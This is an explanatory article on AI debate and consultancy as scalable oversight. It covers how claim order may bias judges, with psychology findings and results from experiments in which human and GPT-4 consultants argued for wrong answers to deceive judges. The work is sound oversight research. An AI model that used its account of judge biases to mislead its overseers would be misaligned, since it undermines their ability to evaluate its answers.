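# Showing judges the proposed answer before or after the evidence in AI debate and consultancy

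## What a judge sees, and when, in debate and consultancy

AI debate is a way of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is correct. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. In consultancy, a simpler arrangement that researchers mostly use as a baseline for debate, one system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Both belong to scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate before a judge from methods, also called "debate", in which several models discuss a problem and then vote.

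### Why the judge is the one who knows less

In debate and consultancy, the least informed party gives the verdict because a better informed judge may not exist. Developers train many AI models on human feedback, which means that people score a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ranked tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise in *AI safety via debate*, the paper that proposed debate. People can demonstrate the easiest tasks themselves. They can't demonstrate others, such as a backflip in a robot's body, but they can tell a good attempt from a bad one. In the hardest tasks, answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided, so that person's score means little. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), training on such scores would produce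 a model that has learned to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

Debate tries to make the score more reliable by adding an equally capable opponent that wins by exposing errors. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one system proposes a vacation in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alaska's advocate points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. Bali's advocate replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known none of this beforehand, and does not have to review every fact about either place. Debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Whether that is true in a given setting is an empirical question, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge.

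To test the idea, experimenters need a judge who knows less than the debaters, and they usually create that gap artificially. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that their extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning.

### Debate and two kinds of consultancy

Take an invented example. A short story follows a supply ship bound for a remote station, and the judge has not read it. The question is why the captain turns back before she arrives. There are two possible answers:

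- A: She believes the station's crew is dead.
- B: She means to sell the cargo.

In a debate, one system argues for A and another for B, and both can quote from the story. In the 2018 proposal, each system picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. Experimenters have usually assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one instead, so the judge always hears an argument for each.

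In assigned consultancy, a single system argues for an answer chosen by the experimenter, which is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced this version as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the consultant tries to mislead the judge on half of the questions. If a judge learns only that the consultant argues for A, the chance that A is true remains 50%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), another paper on scalable oversight, describes this kind of consultancy as a baseline that can induce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

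In open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024) named the arrangement in *Open consultancy* and noted that it closely resembles ordinary training on human feedback, where a model also justifies an answer it chose. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested it in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, alongside open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the opponent must defend the other.

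In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so its claim is itself evidence. If a judge knows that the consultant picks the right answer on 80% of similar questions, and it argues for A, the judge should give A an 80% chance of being right before reading any quotes. Leaning towards the claimed answer may therefore be sound judgment, but the judge would be counting the claim twice if they also read weak quotes as strong because they were offered in support of A. When the experimenter instead assigns the side at random, it is a mistake to lean towards an answer based on the claim alone, because the claim is not evidence.

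### The hidden-passage task

The supply-ship question is modeled on a task used in several of the main debate experiments. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of multiple-choice questions about English passages that average roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The question writers had read the whole passage. Annotators working under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, which suggests that skimming is not enough. Debate researchers show the passage to the debaters or the consultant and hide it from the judge, who sees only their arguments and whatever they quote.

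Michael and colleagues used people as debaters in their main experiment. They picked questions that most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every annotator with unlimited time got right. The stories were public-domain science fiction, so a judge could almost never answer from general knowledge. The researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one from each question's four answers.

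On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. A consultant, speaking alone, got twice as much of both. A round could therefore reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The software certified quotations as verbatim, so a judge could trust the quoted words, but not the debater's interpretation of them or choice of what to leave out. The judge's screen showed the transcript on the right and all the quotes so far on the left, in story order. After each round the judge entered a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more.

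*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same task, with language models as the debaters and consultants. People judged some sessions and models judged others. Sessions ran for three rounds, and each argument could be up to 150 words for a debater and 300 for a consultant. Software compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches in green and other quotations in yellow on the human judge's screen.

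Kenton and colleagues object that the judge's handicap here is artificial, since future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to a text. They therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and other subjects where the judge sees the same material as the debaters. The objection is fair if the task is meant to model supervision of very capable AI, but the hidden passage is convenient for studying when a judge should learn the claim. Judges start with almost no opinion (in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates the judge's opening probability lay between 45% and 55%), so a strong lean later must come from the session. Quotations are also separate items, so an experimenter can show each one with or without labelling the side it supports.

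### Four things to learn, in different orders

By the end of such a session the judge has normally learned four things:

- the question: why does the captain turn back?
- the possible answers: A or B
- the claimed answer: the consultant says A
- the evidence: say, a line from the story that reads "Forty crates, and nobody left to sign for them."

The judge can see these at different moments, but some of them tend to arrive together. In the game that Irving and colleagues described, the systems supply the answers, so the judge learns that "Alaska" is a possible answer at the same time as learning that a system claims it. In the reading experiments, the experimenter supplies both answers, so the judge can see the list before hearing any claims.

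Claims and evidence are harder to separate. An argument that opens with "The captain clearly thinks they are all dead" reveals which answer it supports before the judge reads the first quote. To keep the judge from knowing which answer a system claims, which is called blinding, the experimenter has to show the quotes alone or rewrite the arguments so that they favor no answer.

With the question and the list always at the start, four sequences are worth telling apart.

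| Sequence | At the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first | Question, possible answers, claimed answer | Evidence | Verdict |
| Evidence-first | Question, possible answers | Evidence without the claim | Claimed answer, then verdict |
| Own prediction first | Question, possible answers; the judge records a probability for each | Claimed answer and evidence | Verdict |
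| Claim never shown | Question, possible answers | Evidence without the claim | Verdict |

In a consultancy about the supply ship, an answer-first screen would show the question and the two answers at the top, then the line "The consultant argues for A," and then the quote about the crates. An evidence-first screen would show the same quote below the two answers with no comment. The judge would learn that the consultant offered it in support of A only after reading it and clicking to the next page.

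If the judge's own prediction comes first, the opening page has the question, the two answers and a box for a probability, which the judge must fill in before continuing. If the judge never sees the claim, the page has the question, the answers, the quote and a button for submitting a verdict. The judge never finds out which side picked the quote. That could matter, because the line about the crates fits both answers. The crew may be dead, leaving nobody to sign, or the captain may have noticed that nobody will miss the cargo.

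A judge can record a prediction at more than one point. Michael and colleagues asked for it straight after the question. This is the judge's prior credence, the probability given to each answer before any argument. In a hidden-passage task, it is close to a guess. An experimenter could instead ask after the judge has read the quotes but before the claim appears. The judge would then have recorded a reading of the evidence, which is a much stronger commitment than a guess.

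Real sessions do not always fit one row of the table. When language models judged debates for Khan and colleagues, they read instructions identifying which debater argued for which answer before they read the transcript, so the order was answer-first. The instructions for judging a consultancy listed both answers but not which one the consultant was defending. The model had to learn that from the consultant's argument, so it saw the claim and the evidence more or less at once.

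### Two options, one favored answer, and who speaks first

A list of answers A and B shows the judge the options without singling out either. In a debate between A and B, knowing which debater defends which answer doesn't single one out either, since both have an advocate, but it does tell the judge which answer each quote is meant to support. In a consultancy, knowing the consultant's claim does single out one answer, although the judges in the reading experiments could still see the other.

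A protocol can also give the rival answer no advocate, so the judge hears only one side. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) includes one called Propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and then reports a probability for that answer. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is often in a similar position, with one answer and no list of alternatives. An experiment on people who see one AI recommendation is therefore informative about consultancy, but applying its result to debate needs further justification.

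Speaking order is separate from when the judge learns what each side claims. Kenton and colleagues distinguish simultaneous turns, in which neither debater sees what the other is writing in that round, from sequential turns, in which the second debater can answer the argument just made. In either format, a written debate places one side's argument above the other's, so the judge reads one case first. But a judge can read A's case first while already knowing both claims, or read the quotes for A first while knowing neither. Khan and colleagues randomized the order of the answers for their human judges, which guards against a preference for whichever comes first but doesn't change when the judge learns who claims what.

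None of these three teams varied when the judge learned the proposed answer. Michael and colleagues state as a limitation that they did not test how debate holds up against confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and weighing evidence in favor of what one already believes. The studies therefore leave open whether a judge who knows from the start that the line about the crates is there to support A finds it more convincing than it deserves. They also leave open what such a judge would gain and lose if the experimenter hid the claim, asked for the judge's own prediction first, or randomized the order.

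## How knowing an answer first can inflate the support for it

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, provides a standard for deciding whether a judge overrates a quote. Under this rule, two judges who start from the same view and learn the same things, in any order, should reach the same probability. If the order changes the result, at least one of them has made a mistake.

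### What order should do to a verdict

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how likely that evidence would be if the answer were right, divided by how likely it would be if the answer were wrong. In log odds (the logarithm of the odds), independent pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying, and their order doesn't change the total.

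Suppose the consultant in the supply ship example is open, so it chooses its own answer, and the judge knows it picks the right one 75% of the time. The judge starts at 50% on A, that the captain believes the crew is dead. The consultant argues for A. It is three times as likely to do that when A is right as when B is right, so its claim multiplies the odds on A by 3 and the judge should move to 75%. The judge then reads a line that is four times as likely if B is right as if A is right, perhaps one in which the captain asks what the cargo would fetch. The odds fall from 3 to 3/4, a probability of 43%. A judge who reads the line first drops from 50% to 20%, then hears the claim and rises to the same 43%.

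Suppose the judge, having seen the answer, gives the contrary line only half its weight on the log scale. Half the logarithm of 4 is the logarithm of 2, so the line divides the odds by 2 instead of 4. The judge ends at odds of 3 to 2, or 60%, and picks A where a consistent judge would have picked B.

In assigned consultancy, the consultant is right half the time, so the claim alone is no evidence for or against the answer. A judge who becomes more or less confident in it just from hearing the claim has made an error.

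| Probability of A after the claim and the contrary line | Line at full weight | Line at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultant, right 75% of the time | 43% | 60% |
| Assigned consultant | 20% | 33% |

The same misreading leads the first judge to the wrong verdict but only makes the second somewhat less accurate. This kind of underweighting changes decisions mostly when the claim and the evidence are nearly balanced.

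Real quotes complicate the calculation because a consultant picks them. A consultant arguing for A will show the best lines it can find, so a weak best line counts against A. A quote can therefore rightly be worth less to a judge who knows who chose it and why. The final probability still shouldn't depend on order, but the factor for each item now depends on what the judge already knows. Comparing judges who know the claim with judges who never learn it therefore mixes the information in the claim with any distortion the claim causes. An experimenter can avoid this by comparing judges who learn exactly the same things in a different order.

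Overrating is how much more probable the claimed answer seems to judges who learn it before the evidence than to judges who learn it after the same evidence. If the evidence-first judge in the example gives the line full weight, this difference is 17 percentage points. The difference alone doesn't show which group is wrong. To find out, an experimenter needs to use questions with known answers and check which group's probabilities are more accurate.

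The debate experiments have not measured this gap. Laboratory psychology gives reason to expect one, but much of that evidence comes from people who believed they had learned the true answer, not just a claim.

### Judging the evidence after learning the outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. The founding experiments appear in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel descriptions, about 150 words long, of events they were unlikely to know. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but fought bravely on ground that suited them, and British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The students considered four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with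 a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

One group read only the description. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, but the sentence was true for only one of those groups. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome, given the information in the passage. Students who read no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who read that the British had won. The average for a Gurkha victory was 21.3% among students who read no outcome and 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

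Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with four events. In all 24 comparisons, participants gave an outcome a higher probability when it had been announced, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The announcement multiplied the outcome's odds by an average of 1.96, which is about how much a judge should raise the odds of an answer when a consultant who is right two times in three asserts it without evidence. The less likely an outcome had seemed, the more its announcement raised its odds.

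Fischhoff also asked the students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each statement in the description had been to the outcome. Among Hebrew-speaking students, the statement about officers learning caution averaged 4.28 for those who read no outcome, 5.78 for those who believed that the British had won, and 4.11 for those who believed that the Gurkhas had. For a debate judge, this result matters more than the probabilities, because the known answer changed how much a single statement seemed to count even though its wording stayed the same.

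Some of this increase could be reasonable because, as Fischhoff acknowledged, someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about how such wars go. In a second experiment, 80 students who had all read an outcome were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it, so the announcement should have had no effect. It still added 9.2 points, not significantly less than the original 10.8. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the announcement added 8.7 points.

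Attempts to replicate these results have had mixed outcomes. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a d of 0.12 when they pooled every comparison. The third attempt, by Pinto in 2024, also failed to replicate the effect. Pinto and Seda's team both added measures of depression and reported their null results in nearly the same words, so the two failures may not be independent.

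Two meta-analyses suggest that hindsight bias is modest in size. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effects from 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average d of 0.39. If judgments follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know the outcome would score above the average for those who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17, which converts to a d of about 0.35. They also warned that almanac-style trivia questions can produce unusually large effects.

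### Guessing what a less informed person would think

A judge might try to set the claim aside and ask what the quotes alone would support, which requires estimating what someone who knows less would think. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether people can do this when they have money at stake.

First, 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and predicted each one's earnings per share for 1980. Other students later read the same reports with the actual 1980 figure filled in. Their task was to guess the first group's average prediction, and in one version they earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of it. The actual figure was useless for this, and the best thing to do was ignore it. Camerer and colleagues modeled each guess as a mixture:

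guess = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (what the uninformed group predicted)

The value of w is 0 for a person who completely ignores the extra knowledge and 1 for a person who behaves as if everybody shared it. On average, the students' guesses leaned toward the actual earnings. Telling some of them the right answer after every guess made no detectable difference, though the groups were small (13 students with feedback and 19 without). Students who did the same guessing task without seeing the 1980 figures showed no systematic error, so the task itself did not cause the lean.

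One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, illustrates how the error might arise. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and should have a smaller effect in 1980. A reader who knows the answer sees that adding 30 cents to $3.37 gives almost exactly $3.66, and may assume that anyone would have done the sum. But the acquisition's effect is mentioned in just one sentence on a full page, so a reader without the answer might not notice it.

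A judge in open consultancy risks counting the claim twice. In the earlier example, the contrary line alone put A at 20%, and the line and the claim together put it at 43%. Suppose the judge tries to rate the line by itself but, with a w of 0.5, gets only halfway back from 43% to 20%, to 31.4%. If the judge then adds the claim as separate evidence worth a factor of 3, A comes out at 58%. The procedure is sensible, but the verdict is wrong because the rating of the line already included some of the claim's effect.

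Camerer and colleagues found that a market reduced this bias. When informed students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, their bias was about half that of people judging alone. The less biased traders seem to have known that they were less biased, and they traded somewhat more often. A judge who reads a transcript alone has no market to reduce the bias.

### Testing one answer against the evidence

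Fischhoff's students believed that the announced outcome was true, but a judge knows that a claimed answer may be false. Experiments on explanation are closer to the judge's situation because their participants knew that the answer was hypothetical.

Ross, Lepper and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 1977, as Hirt and Markman (1995) describe in *Multiple Explanation*. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Although they knew the event was made up, they thought it more likely after explaining it. Other researchers got the same result with elections, sporting events and people's own chances of success at anagrams, and one study found that the added confidence was still present a week later.

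Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed these studies and proposed a reason for their results. To explain a possibility, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do this, they look for different information, interpret the evidence differently and neglect the alternatives. Koehler argued that any task that requires people to treat an answer as true will raise their confidence in it, even if they don't write an explanation. An older, simpler account is that someone who has explained an answer has arguments for it fresh in mind, and mistakes the ease of recalling them for a sign that the answer is likely.

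A quote should change the odds of A against B by a factor equal to its likelihood if A is right divided by its likelihood if B is right. On Koehler's account, an answer-first screen causes trouble because a judge who has just read "The consultant argues for A" may consider only the first likelihood. The line about the forty crates fits both answers about equally well, so its factor is close to 1, but a judge who never considers how likely it is under B will count it as support for A.

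A consultant also gives the judge an explanation, whereas participants in the older experiments mostly had to invent their own. According to Tešić and Hahn, who study how explanations affect belief, studies consistently find that being given an explanation also increases confidence in the thing explained. Showing the evidence first would not prevent this, since the judge eventually reads the argument. It could only let the judge weigh the quotes before the argument influences how they interpret them.

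### Jurors who have begun to lean

Once a judge leans toward an answer, they may see new evidence as more favorable to that answer. Psychologists call this predecisional distortion. In 2001 Carlson and Russo tested for it in mock trials, which resemble debate more closely than the other experiments do because two sides compete and the evidence arrives piece by piece.

According to *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), an American Psychological Association press release about a study by Carlson and Russo, 126 students read a civil case and 122 read a criminal one. They read the background and opening arguments first, then the witnesses' affidavits. As they read, they marked which side each item favored, which verdict they were leaning toward, and how confident they were that this verdict would win in the end. Carlson and Russo then repeated the procedure with 148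 people from a Wisconsin county's jury pool. In total, 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors distorted the evidence at least somewhat toward the verdict they were leaning toward. The prospective jurors distorted it about twice as much as the students, and distortion grew with confidence in the leading verdict.

Those percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because they should be compared with 50%. If people's ratings varied at random, about half would favor the leader by chance. The initial preference and the ratings may also have a common cause. A juror who generally sympathizes with plaintiffs will both favor the plaintiff and rate each item as helping the plaintiff, without the first causing the second. Experimenters can rule this out by creating the initial preference themselves. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*,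 a paper on risky choices, cites experiments that did so and still found distortion. It also cites findings of distortion among auditors, salespeople and physicians, so the effect is not limited to students.

Stating the answer first could give judges a preference in the same way. Even if a judge has good reason to lean toward an open consultant's answer, that preference could then bias how they read everything that follows.

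### Warnings, rewards and considering the opposite

Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that telling judges to disregard an answer would achieve little. The instruction reduced the answer's effect from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that chance could explain. Carlson and Russo's participants still distorted the evidence after watching a 20-minute video, made for real jurors in Wisconsin, that told them not to form hasty opinions. All of them saw the video, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Carlson and Russo also mention unpublished evidence that people can avoid or greatly reduce the distortion if they are made aware of it, so warnings that describe the specific error may work better than a general call for patience.

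Rewarding accuracy doesn't seem to help much either. Camerer and colleagues paid people for it and still found the bias. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered set of experiments with 1,968 people, also found that incentives had little or no effect on how much an earlier number pulls later estimates toward it.

Giving people a specific mental exercise has worked better. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston compared two instructions for people reading evidence on whether the death penalty deters murder. Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) gives the wording. One group had to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and weigh the evidence like a fair judge or juror. The other group instead had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The second instruction, called considering the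 opposite, corrected more of the bias, and did so again in a parallel experiment on impressions of personality.

A judge could ask almost the same question: would the line about the crates look this strong if the consultant had offered it for B? Asking this makes the judge consider the half of the factor that concerns B, which judges tend to skip when they read the answer first. Asking the judge to be fair doesn't have this effect, and a judge who has skipped that half may still feel fair.

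Hirt and Markman asked people to explain either one or two possible outcomes of an event. In two experiments, explaining a second outcome made judgments less biased even when it wasn't the opposite of the first. People had apparently gone on to consider further possibilities that nobody had mentioned. A third experiment showed that the plausibility of the alternative mattered. They also mention earlier work by Anderson in which explaining both possible answers before seeing any evidence reduced bias. A judging session could include this step without hiding anything. Before seeing the claim, the judge would write a sentence on what to expect in the story if A were correct and another for B.

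The exercise has limits. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff asked people to explain how an experiment could have had the opposite result, which reduced hindsight bias but didn't remove it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records that Chen and colleagues also reproduced the basic bias from that study, with 608 people and an effect size of d = 0.40. According to *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment*, a review of work on hindsight, the size of the bias depends on how easily the known outcome and its alternatives come to mind. A judge who struggles to build a case for B might therefore take that difficulty as a sign that B is wrong. This is a real risk in a hidden-passage task, because the consultant may have left out the lines that would support B.

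### An anchor before or after the background

Few of these experiments varied only when people learned the answer. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, came close in a study of anchoring, the pull of a first value on later judgments. They analyzed the answers of 289 people, recruited online, who each estimated eight quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi and the number of symphonies Mozart wrote. Before estimating, each person saw background information and an anchor, a number that was clearly too high or too low. Some saw the anchor first, and the others saw the background information first.

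The measure was the distance between the estimate and the anchor, divided by the distance between the true value and the anchor. An estimate equal to the anchor scores 0, and one as far from the anchor as the truth scores 1. People who saw the anchor first averaged 0.51, and people who saw it last averaged 0.68. So the anchor influenced estimates more when it came before the background, although it was fresher in memory when it came after. Wu and colleagues report the difference as d = 0.52.

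The reported d of 0.52 doesn't fit their other numbers. The two averages and their spreads (0.20 and 0.23) imply a d of about 0.79, and the test statistic, t = 6.42 with 287 degrees of freedom, implies about 0.76. Both lie outside their own confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.68. The discrepancy matters because they had predicted an effect between 0.35 and 0.55 and present 0.52 as confirmation. The prediction was not very risky anyway. It multiplies a term of about 0.05 by a constant fitted to earlier anchoring studies, and the constant has to be between 7 and 11 to give the predicted range. They describe the study as preregistered but offer the preregistration only on request, and the paper links to no data.

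All three versions of the effect size are in the same direction, and a moderate advantage for seeing the background first is believable. But 0.52 is not a reliable measurement, and it should not be applied to a judge choosing between A and B, because an implausible number that nobody argued for is different from a claimed answer. The metastudy on anchoring adds two reasons for caution. A page break between the anchor and the estimate made little difference, so separating a claim from the verdict may not be enough. The results also fit poorly with the theory that anchors work by bringing matching information to mind, which is the version of anchoring most similar to reading quotes with a claimed answer in mind.

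Wu and colleagues also tested 12 language models, which is relevant when the judge is a model. An anchor early in an eight-sentence text shifted the models' estimates more than an anchor late in the text. They attribute this to the models processing text from left to right, so that the internal representation of a quote can depend on a claim that came earlier but not on one that comes later. This is a plausible explanation of how seeing the answer first could distort a model's judgment. Their theorem that order effects are unavoidable is less impressive, because it assumes that the model's output depends on position. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, are also several generations old.

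### From one known answer to two rival claims

These findings apply more easily to consultancy than to debate. In consultancy, the judge hears one claim with one explanation, much as people did in the experiments on explanation. A debate judge who knows both claims has no single answer to test the evidence against.

Debate also builds in a form of considering the opposite, because the opponent writes out the case for the other answer and the judge doesn't have to invent it. If Hirt and Markman are right about plausibility, this should work best when the wrong answer is tempting. Michael and colleagues deliberately kept the most tempting wrong answer for their debates. If the wrong answer is far-fetched, the protection could be weaker, but the judge would also need it less.

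Even if knowing the claims inflates the support a judge sees in the quotes, it may do so for both sides. Suppose the two answers start at even odds, A's quotes should multiply the odds of A by 2, and B's should multiply the odds of B by 4. The correct probability for A is then 33%. A judge who doubles the log weight of every quote uses factors of 4 and 16 instead, and gives A 20%. This judge is overconfident but still picks B, because the distortion has to favor one side to change the verdict.

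Knowing the answer first could also make a judge undervalue the evidence for it. Fischhoff's students had no reason to doubt the outcome an experimenter gave them, while a judge knows that a debater wants to win and chose the quotes accordingly. Some suspicion is justified, but a judge can discount good evidence because of who presented it. Showing the evidence first would then raise the probability the judge gives the claimed answer instead of lowering it. Laboratory work offers little guidance on how these pressures combine in debates, which are persuasive and include information that strongly favors one choice. Marshall (2025), in *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence*, points out that earlier studies of distortion had used neither persuasive settings nor information of that kind.

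Adding a second claim may not solve the problem, and the main reason for doubt is how Carlson and Russo's jurors behaved. They knew there were two sides and had read opening arguments before the affidavits, but most of them still read the evidence as more favorable than it was to whichever side they had begun to favor. A debate judge could do the same after a single round. The judge's own early lean would then bias the judgment, even if the two claims had canceled each other out.

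## What the hidden-passage debates of 2023 and 2024 reveal about claims shown at the start

Most of the evidence on human judges in hidden-passage debates comes from two experiments, one that Michael and colleagues ran in 2023 and one that Khan and colleagues published in 2024. In both, judges learned who was arguing for which answer as soon as the arguments began, so neither experiment can show what delaying that information would have changed. But they show how often judges sided with a single claimed answer and how early some of them stopped listening.

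### The 2023 experiment, screen by screen

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six belonged to the research team. In a debate, the judge recorded a prior credence, and then the two debaters made simultaneous opening statements, which the judge received together. In a consultancy, the judge received one opening argument, and the speaker's label (A or B) showed which answer the speaker supported. The judge could question the speakers after every round.

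So the judges committed to a number before they knew any claim, then got the claim and the first quotes at the same time. When a session ended, the judge's score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Leaving the penalty aside, a judge who reports 50% always scores −1. Reporting 90% for the right answer scores −0.15, and reporting 90% for the wrong one scores −3.32. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. The penalty was small enough that a judge at 90% would still gain from a round that raised the figure to 92%. The score only decided a judge's place on a leaderboard, since the pay was hourly.

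The experiment produced 413 sessions. The AI debaters and consultants were a 2023 version of GPT-4, and all the judges were people.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

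The 10-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The comparison also wasn't tightly controlled. Debates began in February 2023, but Michael and colleagues didn't develop the consultancy format until June, and the pool of participants changed in between. With AI speakers, they detected no difference between the two formats.

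### How often judges accepted a single claimed answer

At the end of a consultancy, the judge either accepts or rejects the consultant's answer. Accepting it is correct only when the consultant is honest, so we can calculate how often judges accepted the claim from their accuracy with honest and dishonest consultants.

Michael and colleagues report that dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, so if half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones. They would then have accepted a correct claim about 88% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, or about 64% of claims overall.

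The 88% is an inference, since the paper's text gives neither that figure nor the number of honest consultants, and random assignment over 96 sessions rarely produces an exactly even split. If honest consultants made up 40% to 60% of the sessions, the acceptance rate for an even mix would be between about 62% and 68%. The session records that Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) deposited in New York University's data archive should show the exact split. Sampling error is a larger source of uncertainty, at about 10 points either way. Even so, the human consultants probably won more than half the time.

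Judges showed no overall tendency to accept the AI consultants' claims. They accepted 74% of the correct claims and 13% of the wrong ones, so they were right 74% of the time when the AI was honest and 87% of the time when it was dishonest. The two acceptance rates average about 44%, which is below half, but with 76 sessions the difference could easily be chance.

| | Human consultants | AI consultants |
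|---|---|---|
| Judges accepted the claim when it was correct | about 88% | 74% |
| Judges accepted the claim when it was wrong | 40% | 13% |
| Judges accepted the claim overall | about 64% | about 44% |
| Claim was correct when judges accepted it | about 69% | about 85% |
| Claim was wrong when judges rejected it | about 83% | about 77% |

Judges learned the claim at the same point whether the consultant was human or AI, but they leaned toward only the human consultants. This suggests that a stated answer is not enough on its own to win judges over. After stating the claim, human consultants supplied an average of 402 characters of new quotation per round, out of a permitted 500, while the AI supplied 169. About a quarter of what the AI quoted repeated earlier quotes. The AI, GPT-4, was also bad at arguing for wrong answers, and some judges got it to make the case for the other side just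 by asking.

Judges may even have undervalued the AI's correct claims. They rejected 26% of them, about twice the rate for honest human consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can resolve their doubts by catching the AI in a clumsy lie, but when the AI is honest there is no lie to catch, so they stay doubtful. Most of the psychology predicts the opposite error. The result also depends on a weak consultant. Current models argue far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, so the 44% is a poor guide to how judges would treat them.

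### Why 64% does not prove that judges overrated the claim

A judge can rationally accept more than half of the claims even when only half are correct, so the 64% acceptance rate is not by itself evidence of a 14-point bias. Suppose a judge gives the claimed answer a 69% probability in the 64 of every 100 sessions that end in acceptance, and 17% in the other 36. According to the table, those are the right probabilities. They also average to about 50% across all 100 sessions, as they should when half the claims are correct. The judge often sides with the consultant because mild support for a claim is more common than strong evidence against it.

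The better test is the average final probability that judges gave to the claimed answer. In assigned consultancy, that average should be 50% for a well-calibrated judge, however often the judge sides with the consultant. An average of 58%, for example, would mean judges overrated claims by 8 points. Michael and colleagues don't report this number, but their judges entered a probability after every round, so someone could calculate it from the archived records.

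A simple count of acceptances treats a barely persuaded judge the same as one who was fooled completely. In one published transcript, a consultant defended the wrong answer to a question about why a spy in a Cold War story sold weapons to some Cubans. The judge stayed at or near 50% for most of eleven rounds, then sided with the consultant at 60% while remarking that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

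These judges had also practiced. In regular feedback sessions, the group discussed what had gone wrong and how to handle consultants. The advice included confronting the consultant with a story in which the other answer is right and asking for evidence against that answer. This resembles considering the opposite, the exercise that reduced bias in the laboratory. An untrained judge might accept more than 64% of claims from the same consultants.

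### The 2024 experiment

Khan and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled comparison, with language models as the speakers. They hired 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. In the main test, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

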